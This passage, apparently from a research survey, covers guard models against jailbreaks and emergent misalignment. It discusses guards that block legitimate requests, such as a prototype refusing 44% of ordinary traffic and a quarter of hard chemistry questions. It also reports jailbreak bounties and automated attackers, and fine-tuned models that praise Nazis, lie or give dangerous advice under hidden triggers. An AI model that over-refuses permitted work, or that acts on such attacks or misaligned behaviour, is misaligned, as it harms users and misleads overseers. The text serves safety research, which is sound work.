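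Loss of meaning explains the largest drops better. The similarity score was 0.634 with human data, 0.619 to 0.645 with toxic versions of neutral sentences, and 0.472 to 0.559 with toxic versions of reviews. Pletenev and colleagues themselves note that adding insults to an already negative sentence often changes its meaning. A different version of their explanation could still be right, because a model can produce many different insults but use one of them most of the time, as some of these models did, and a count of distinct words would not show that.

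These results are weak evidence about detection. A rewriting model learns from the match between a toxic sentence and its neutral original, so a change of meaning spoils the example. A classifier isn't given the original, so it can still learn from an altered sentence if that sentence is toxic, because the label is still correct.

### Replacing real posts instead of adding to them

Generated text can be useful without improving accuracy, because researchers can share it when they cannot share the original posts. In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?* (2024), Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli had a language model rewrite the posts in existing English datasets, then trained classifiers on the rewritten versions alone. These classifiers performed about as well as ones trained on the originals, and sometimes better. They also seemed to perform better on posts from other datasets. In a manual check, the rewritten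 text could not be traced back to the original posts online.

Rewriting existing posts is easier than inventing hate speech from nothing, because each text starts from something one person wrote and another labelled. Text that models write without such a starting point is a less dependable replacement for real posts. When Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz trained classifiers only on Curie's output, macro F1 on the Davidson tweets fell from 92 to 46. The loss was not statistically significant on three of their six datasets, but with five test runs and large variation between them, only a very large loss would have reached significance. Rewriting can preserve a dataset but cannot fill gaps in it, because somebody must first have collected the posts.

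### When generating text is worthwhile

Generating toxic text is most likely to help when real examples are scarce. In the 2023 experiments, most of the benefit disappeared as the number of real examples rose from 500 to 2,000, and ToxiGAN's lead was greatest with the least real data. But scarcity also makes it harder to generate text well, because developers must use the same few examples to train both the generator and the classifier that filters its output. A developer with only 500 examples would often do better to spend the first day labelling more.

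Implicit toxicity is the other promising case. A language model can produce kinds of polite hostility that existing posts do not contain, which repeating or editing those posts cannot do. ToxiGen helped on collections of mostly implicit hate, patronising language was the only category to gain from Curie, and ToxiGAN was strongest where the classes depended on more than offensive words. None of these results is conclusive, but they all suggest that generated text helps with implicit toxicity. A generator can add much less for blunt insults, because collected datasets already contain many of them.

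The evidence for checking labels is mixed. In the 2025 study, training sets with more accurate labels did not reliably produce better classifiers. But those texts had all passed a filter, and annotators confirmed at least 74% of the labels on texts that made enough sense to judge. OpenAI's moderation classifier got worse when its developers added a large amount of synthetic text with unchecked labels. Checking matters most for sentences that name a minority, where wrong labels add to false alarms. People can check a sample from each group and each generator, and discard a batch if too many of its labels are wrong.

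Before generating text with a language model, a developer can try repetition, word edits and back-translation, which take little effort and have matched or beaten language models in several of the fairest comparisons. Generated text is worth keeping if it improves on the best of these methods by more than the variation between training runs, when tested on real posts from a source that neither the generator nor the classifier has seen. The test should report recall and false alarms for each group. Few published studies meet that standard, and the ones that come closest found gains of about one point.

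## Does synthetic harmful data make chatbot safeguards harder to defeat?

A hate speech detector mostly classifies posts that people wrote for each other. A chatbot's guard model also has to stop people who are trying to defeat it. Many of them use jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a chatbot to give help it normally refuses.

Guard models screen for abuse and for requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. These requests can be polite and technical, and may resemble questions from students or safety officers. A false negative could let someone obtain dangerous instructions, and a false positive denies help to a person with a legitimate reason to ask.

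Determined users can also try more than once. If a guard stops 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of getting through at least once. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect. Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, flagged 98% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, in their original wording. An automated attacker with up to 60 tries per request got 99.7% of them past it. In practice, an operator could suspend an account that keeps setting off the guard, but the experiment did not allow for this.

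Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most questions in a subject, because a person without expertise would need many answers in a row. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple model. It assumes that a fully detailed answer gives someone a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer a 50% chance. If a safeguard lets through full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing all ten steps of a ten-step process then falls from about 60% without the safeguard to 7% with it. The model probably exaggerates the protection, because real users can ask follow-up questions and correct their mistakes. It still shows why developers test whether one attack can answer a whole list of questions.

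### From written rules to training examples

The guard that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the best-documented one trained mainly on synthetic data. They made the training set in six steps:

1. They wrote a constitution listing forbidden and allowed kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list included obtaining and producing restricted chemicals, and the allowed list included school chemistry, household products and common medicines. Other kinds of harm, such as phishing, also counted as allowed, because this guard's only job was to detect help with chemical weapons.
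2. A helpful-only model wrote requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another language model removed any refusals, which would otherwise have put harmless text under the harmful label.
4. The team multiplied the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. For automated red teaming, a helpful-only model wrote additional attacks.
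6. The team added a pool of harmless requests and answers from contractors, so that the guard would also learn what ordinary use looks like.

They trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops.

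The system cannot undo a decision to stop, so one brief false alarm is enough to block a harmless answer. To account for this, the training loss first uses the classifier's current score at each token, then gradually switches to the highest score so far. Suppose the scores for a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. At the last token, the loss is −log(1 − 0.2), or about 0.22, with the current score, but −log(1 − 0.8), or about 1.61, with the highest score. Using the highest score therefore penalises the false alarm much more heavily, but doing so from the start could make training unstable, because each correction would come from a single token.

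### A prototype that refused almost half of ordinary traffic

For the first test, Sharma and colleagues put prototype classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

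Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Even when the team combined all of each person's attacks, the most successful participant got full detail on only six questions. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

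However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Refusing so much makes a guard harder to jailbreak, so the prototype's results are weak evidence of how a usable guard would perform. The team therefore ran a tenth of the participants' prompts through other versions. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model, 14% against Claude with its normal safety training and 0.5% with the prototype classifiers added. They succeeded even less often against an improved guard, which refused only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. But the participants had designed these attacks against the prototype, and might have found others if they had faced the improved version.

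### A usable version, tested on machine-made attacks

The second test used a guard for chemical weapons only. Its classifiers came from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the team gave them more training data, more kinds of rewriting and a much longer list of allowed topics. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, gives the main results. On 10,000 machine-made jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% for Claude alone to 4.4% with the guard. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The guard increased the computation required by 23.7%.

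The gain seems to hold for unfamiliar attacks. Sharma and colleagues built a test set of 5,681 attempts using techniques and rewriting methods they had not used to expand the training data, and some of the jailbreaks were entirely new. But all the attempts concerned the same ten questions, and the team used its own jailbreak data to choose the classifiers' thresholds. Both could make the classifiers look more effective than they would be against new attackers.

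The average false positive rate also hides a much larger cost for people who ask about chemistry:

| Harmless text | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations with Claude | 0.38% more than without them |
| Conversations about chemistry | 3.4% more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder science benchmark | 26% |

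A classifier that blocks a quarter of difficult chemistry questions would seriously hinder a working chemist, even if most users never noticed it. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors while catching the same share of attacks, so some of the errors were probably due to limited ability in chemistry.

### What the synthetic data contributed

Sharma and colleagues also tried giving the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions for spotting harmful text, with or without 32 of the training examples. The classifiers trained on synthetic data stopped more jailbreaks, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run, so the training provided a benefit that instructions and a few examples did not. The team did not compare the synthetic data with an equal amount of text written by people, which would be hard to collect for chemical weapons.

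Classifiers trained on larger fractions of the synthetic data also caught substantially more attacks at the same false positive limits. Using more kinds of rewriting generally helped too. Because the false positive limits stayed fixed, the classifiers had become better at separating harmful text from harmless text, rather than simply stricter.

Adding synthetic examples of allowed topics also made the guard better at catching attacks, improving its robustness by more than 40%. Suppose a classifier gives many innocent chemistry questions scores of up to 0.9. To keep false positives low, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If further training brings the innocent questions below 0.4, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch that attack. The guard got worse when the team left out any one of harmless chemistry, harmless text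 on other subjects, or harmful text on other subjects.

Poor examples can make a classifier worse, though. Attacks from automated red teaming had improved the prototype, but the team left them out of the second system because many of the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories. The developers recommend keeping a generated attack only if it gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, and removing refusals and irrelevant answers. They did not test all of this advice in controlled experiments.

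### The public challenge and Constitutional Classifiers++

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

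In the automated test, no single technique got the chatbot to answer all ten questions. In the challenge, people found within a week a technique that worked on all eight of their questions, which suggests that held-out attacks written by a machine are easier to stop than attacks by inventive people. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the guard while they worked.

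In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's next system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that an answer could look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. This stopped more attacks but cost 50% more to run, so they then used a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

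In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. A chatbot's network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it writes. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score, which takes almost no extra computation because the chatbot has already computed the activations. Training averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so a single high score is less likely to cause a false alarm. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

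Participants tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. The table counts high-risk attacks, meaning those that got the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
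| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but the counts are small. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The results are therefore consistent with a large improvement but do not establish its size. The reduction in computation is much clearer.

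Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the table, however, the older design's rate is 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of attempts. That is encouraging, but participants in the bounty programme for the third system in the table did not find one either. Experts outside that programme later found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

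Only about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never been in the training data. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers. All these systems used the same general method to make synthetic data, so most of the improvement probably came from the new design. The probe needed only about a quarter of the exchange data, and Cunningham and colleagues found that adding more did not help. The benefits of more data therefore depend on the type of classifier.

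### A guard that retrains on each new threat

New attacks keep appearing after a guard is in use, so some developers retrain their guards repeatedly. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system at Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen whose customers include banks. The guard is small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and screens text in Chinese and English. Each round of retraining works as follows:

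1. Security staff confirm a new jailbreak technique or harmful subject that the guard handles badly, and collect at least 30 examples.
2. Several language models write about 4,000 samples, half of them harmful and half harmless.
3. An automated checker looks for wrong labels and runs the current guard on each sample eight times. It keeps every sample that the guard gets wrong even once or is unsure about, along with some of the easier ones. This usually leaves 50% to 70% of the samples.
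4. The system trains a new guard from the original base model on the samples kept from every round so far, so that learning about a new threat does not erase what earlier rounds taught.
5. The new guard goes into use if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and its F1 on earlier threats has fallen by no more than five points. Otherwise, it gets more training or new data.

Many of the harmless samples are near-misses, which resemble the harmful ones in wording or subject but ask for something acceptable. For a harmful subject such as help with illegal gambling, all the harmless samples are near-misses, including text that discourages gambling. For a new jailbreak technique, the system rewrites ordinary harmless requests in the technique's style, so the style alone does not predict the label.

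Ming and colleagues followed the guard through six rounds. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's older manual process. The table gives F1 as a percentage. The team reproduced some attacks from published research. These use the same general technique as the attacks the company found, but they were never in the training data.

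| Test | Original guard | Just before the relevant round | Just after it | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique, company's test | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| First technique, reproduced attacks | 74.8 | 74.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
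| Second jailbreak technique, company's test | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Second technique, reproduced attacks | 82.2 | 88.6 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| Third jailbreak technique, company's test | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Third technique, reproduced attacks | 71.5 | 77.3 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

The scores just after each round are high partly because the company does not release a version that scores below 95 on the new threat. The reproduced attacks are a fairer test. The guard scored 92 to 98 on them, which suggests that it learned to recognise the general technique as well as the examples in its training data.

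The synthetic data made the guard much harder to defeat with the kinds of attack it had trained on, but gave only modest protection against new ones. Five rounds of training on other threats raised its score on the third jailbreak technique from 58.0 to 68.7, and one round on that technique raised it to 97.0.

Retraining also reduced false positives in the two cases where the team reported them separately. The original guard caught 97% of harmful requests that used the second jailbreak technique, but only because it blocked most requests in that style, including 67% of harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 98% and wrongly blocked 1.7%. For gambling, the share of harmful requests caught rose from 43% to 99%, while the false positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. Average F1 on six general safety tests rose slightly, from 85.3% to 86.8%, so there was no sign that retraining had made the guard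 worse overall.

The system handled 14 of the 15 new threats that appeared between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language that has little available text and in which the models that write the samples are also weak. The system covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it may miss attacks that develop over a longer conversation.

### Training the attacker and the guard together

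Sangfor's system can respond to an attack only after it appears. DARWIN instead searches for new attacks while the guard is training. It keeps a library of attack strategies, adds ones that work, and uses the guard's recent mistakes to choose what to try next. The attacker's weights do not change, unlike those of the attacker models trained with reinforcement learning.

The guard starts from Qwen3Guard and trains on the resulting attacks. Its loss adds its error on each disguised request to its error on the original wording, with equal weights, so a guard that learned to recognise disguises but forgot how to judge plain requests would still have a high loss. The training set also contains harmless requests, which the attacker disguises too.

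Qi and colleagues compared this with simpler methods, using the same number of samples and amount of computing. The table shows the average share of harmful requests caught across nine benchmarks.

| Training method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of synthetic attacks | 89.6% |
| New attacks from a fixed library of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks from a fixed library of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
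| Growing library that ignores the guard's mistakes | 91.7% |
| Full DARWIN method | 95.0% |

Qwen3Guard caught 84.7% on the same benchmarks, so a fixed set of synthetic attacks helped on its own. Training the attacker and guard together roughly doubled the gain.

The team also held out whole families of attacks from training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the library contained 50 strategies, and further training with the same library reduced that only to 49%. When the library contained 200 strategies, they still succeeded 26% of the time against the final guard. More varied training attacks therefore seem to make the guard much more resistant to new ones.

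The guard produced few false positives on everyday text, allowing nearly all the requests in six ordinary benchmarks. It also allowed 97.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). It allowed only 80% of the harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors, a second over-refusal test, though that was the best result among the guards tested. Its harmless training requests came from OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark, so it had already trained on similar material.

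### Why near-misses matter

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of harmless examples by removing them. PIQA, in the table below, is a set of everyday questions about how physical objects work.

| Harmless requests in training | PIQA questions allowed | Harmless JBB-Behaviors requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Included and disguised like the attacks | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Included without disguises | 81.5% | 59.0% |
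| None | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both changes made the guard catch more harmful requests, so a developer who measured only that would have chosen a much worse guard. If every disguised request in the training set is harmful, the guard can learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm, just as a hate speech classifier can learn to treat the name of a minority as a sign of hate.

A guard trained with few harmless examples can start flagging harmless requests, as *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers trained Llama Guard 3 on 773 harmful requests and 227 harmless ones, each with a short analysis written by another model. The share of disguised harmful requests that the guard caught rose from 51% to 92%, and on a separate collection of jailbreaks, the attackers' success rate fell from 10.3% to 1.8%. But the guard also flagged 142 of 945 harmless requests, or 15%,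 compared with less than 5% before training. The new errors were overwhelmingly on harmless requests that looked like attacks, such as those that used a fictional setting or mentioned computer security. The shortage of harmless examples may not be the only cause, because the guard also learned to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Near-misses are harder to write than ordinary harmless text because a small change in the request can change the correct label. Sangfor's checker therefore writes a specific description of the boundary for each new threat instead of relying on a general question about whether a text is harmful. Anthropic says targeted examples near the boundary could further improve its own classifiers.

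### How current systems fare

Current chatbots are still vulnerable to persistent attackers. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the automated attacker had up to 60 tries per request and got harmful answers from GPT-5.5 on 93.7% of HarmBench requests and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 78.2%. HarmBench covers many kinds of harm, so these figures do not measure how well the strictest safeguards protect a narrow area such as chemical weapons.

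Developers can fix a known weakness quickly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Claude Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. But this result covers only one known technique, and the experience at Sangfor suggests that protection against the next one could be much weaker.

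Over-refusal is also still a practical problem. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still blocked work that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, such as some virology and toxicology. A guard can therefore refuse very few requests overall and still block people in one profession so often that its developer has to change it.

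Some safeguards now check for misuse after the chatbot has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. This is too many for automatic blocking, but more manageable when each flag has a priority score for human review. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

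## Does training on toxic data spread toxic behaviour?

Many guard models learn from harmful text that another language model wrote. Training on such text, or training a model to write it, could make a model abusive in situations where its developers didn't intend it to be. The evidence differs for each way the behaviour could spread.

| Possible route | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A generator trained to write abuse becomes harmful in other ways | Shown in part, mostly with training data other than hate speech |
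| A language model that is both guard and chatbot picks up abuse while learning to detect it | Feared, apparently without a direct public test |
| Generated text leaks into the training sets of later models | Small shares of bad data have had effects in experiments, but harm from leaked classifier data is only feared |
| A model's outputs pass on a trait that is not visible in the text | Shown in experiments on other traits |

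A classifier that outputs only a score cannot write abuse, so these risks concern models that can still write.

### Toxic text as prompt or as response

Developers usually fine-tune a chat model on prompt-response pairs. The loss is the sum of −log *p* over the response tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given all the tokens before it. Prompt tokens normally don't count towards the loss.

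The effect of an insult in the training data therefore depends on whether it is in the prompt or the response. A generator is trained to produce the insult as its response, which makes it more likely to write insults. A guard is given the insult as part of the prompt and trained to respond with a verdict such as "unsafe", so the verdict becomes more likely. This never directly trains the guard to write insults, but indirect effects are still possible, because a model uses the same weights to process prompts and generate responses, and fine-tuning can change behaviour far from the training task.

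### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can cause bad behaviour well beyond coding. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict Betley and colleagues' result in a survey registered in advance.

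The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would wish for. Researchers sample many answers to each, and another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

The rates vary greatly between models and training methods. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions across eight open models. Such training can make a model praise Nazis, but it does not do so reliably.

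### The same code, requested for teaching

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One had secure answers to the same programming requests. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that each user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned.

The teaching version is the more informative control because the model learned to write the same code and only the apparent reason for writing it changed. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving insecure code to someone who wanted ordinary code implies bad intentions, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

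This matters for toxic text because developers usually have a legitimate reason for producing it. The result suggests that broad misbehaviour is less likely if a generator's training prompts ask for hateful sentences as examples for a detector than if the abuse appears unrequested. The reason has to be in the text the model trains on, so a label in a separate column or a note in the dataset's documentation can't have this effect.

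The protection is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset and asked them the eight questions. Almost no answers were misaligned when they asked plainly, but 7.1% were when they worded each question like the training requests, as if from a teacher preparing class materials. In one example, the model answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o was much less affected, with 0.3% of answers misaligned when the questions were worded as if from a teacher.

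Stating a purpose for the training data therefore seems to limit where the misbehaviour appears, but it doesn't always prevent it. These experiments used code, so hateful text requested for training a classifier could have a weaker or stronger effect.

### Which datasets caused broad misalignment?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the effect in other kinds of data. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers and tested the resulting models with 44 prompts.

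Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, a model suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and insecure code had a smaller effect than bad advice. The results were similar for a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, so the usual training to refuse harmful requests gave no meaningful protection.

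Reinforcement learning can also cause misalignment without any prewritten bad answers. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became misaligned in several subjects. A helpful-only version was affected more strongly. Many attacker models learn similarly, from rewards for producing harmful results, so they could become misaligned too. But the experiment rewarded bad advice to users, which differs from finding another model's weaknesses.

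Mixing in good data raised the amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment. With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. These proportions are specific to this test and are not safe limits. Inside the model, a feature associated with misalignment became more active when only 5% of the data was bad.

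Text written by people had a much weaker effect. Wang and colleagues trained models on vulnerable code from public projects, poor answers to mathematics questions, and general questions and answers, some of which broke OpenAI's content rules. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but these models were also becoming incoherent. When the team excluded models that were too incoherent, ordinary GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time after training on any of the human datasets. Flawed human data was only slightly and inconsistently worse than good human data, and having GPT-4o lightly reword the answers reduced the problem. An unfamiliar writing style may therefore have disrupted the model more than the content did.

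None of these datasets consisted of hate speech, and Wang and colleagues did not rule out a stronger effect from more malicious human text. The results therefore do not show that real hate speech is safer to train on than generated hate speech.

### Recovery, and what remains hidden

The misalignment was easy to reverse on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues continued training the insecure-code model on secure code, and the misaligned answers had almost disappeared after 120 examples by one of the paper's counts and 200 by another. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had declined but were still above their original level.

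The standard questions can also fail to reveal remaining misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The questions had nothing to do with code, but the string format resembled the insecure training data.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain questions | GPT-4.1, Python format |
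|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Cutting insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training data barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment when the prompt resembled that data. Some misalignment remained even at 5%.

Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python format, though this was still about ten times the rate with plain questions.

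A subject can also trigger misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. By analogy, a generator trained on abuse about one minority might behave well until a conversation turns to that minority. Safety tests of such a model should therefore include harmless questions about every group in the training data.

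### A bad persona or ordinary generalisation?

Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. To investigate, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations down into features, most of which are inactive at any given moment. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues called the most influential feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of misaligned models suppressed such answers. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens its tendency to imitate characters who would give such answers and who also behave badly in other ways. If they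 are right, abusive training data is a particular concern, because abuse is typical of the characters this feature represents.

Other explanations concern the training process. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and efficient. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) examined LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A higher rank makes the matrices larger and allows more complicated changes. Misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50, in tests of ranks from 2 to 512. Cundy suggests that tightly limiting the changes pushes training towards altering the model's personality instead of adding a skill.

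Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the persona account makes the effect sound more mysterious than it is. They tried to predict, before any fine-tuning, which prompts would later draw harmful answers:

1. They ran the original model on the prompts in the bad dataset and averaged its activations to find the dataset's centre.
2. They ran the same model on 822 test prompts and measured how far each one was from that centre. The distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity.
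3. They fine-tuned the model on the bad dataset and had GPT-5.4 score its answers to the test prompts for harmfulness.

Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Before fine-tuning, the average was only −0.07.

The figure of −0.73 overstates how well the method predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the random variation, and reported the correlation for the network layer where it was strongest. Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a random token to the end of a prompt could greatly change how harmful the answers were, but the correlation between that change and distance was only −0.06 to −0.12.

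The same team found further evidence against a single evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil, the answers were more harmful on average than those of the fine-tuned models, but harmfulness had almost no consistent relationship with distance from the training data. Changing the format of the examples, by rewriting bad medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, also changed how often models misbehaved. The less effective format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

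They also compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

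Distance helps predict where a model will misbehave, but only the persona account could explain why a model trained on flawed code would express contempt for women. The persona account does not explain why some prompts are affected much more than others. The hidden misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found fits the distance account well, since it appeared when prompts resembled the training data. On that account, a generator trained to write abusive chat messages should be most likely to misbehave in ordinary chats, while training a guard to return short verdicts in a fixed format should affect conversation less. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on toxic text.

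### Toxicity can appear without toxic training data

A single misalignment rate does not show whether a model has become abusive, dishonest or dangerous in some other way. Domingues and colleagues therefore built EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that scores eight behaviours separately, including abusive content, discrimination and deception. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad financial advice would not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

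The score is (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (1 − *r*₁), where *r*₁ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*₂ is the rate afterwards. If abusive answers rise from 20% to 40%, the score is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every counted answer shows the behaviour after fine-tuning. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | All behaviours | Abusive content | Discrimination |
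|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.644 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.311 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.178 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.173 | 0.207 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.162 | 0.224 |
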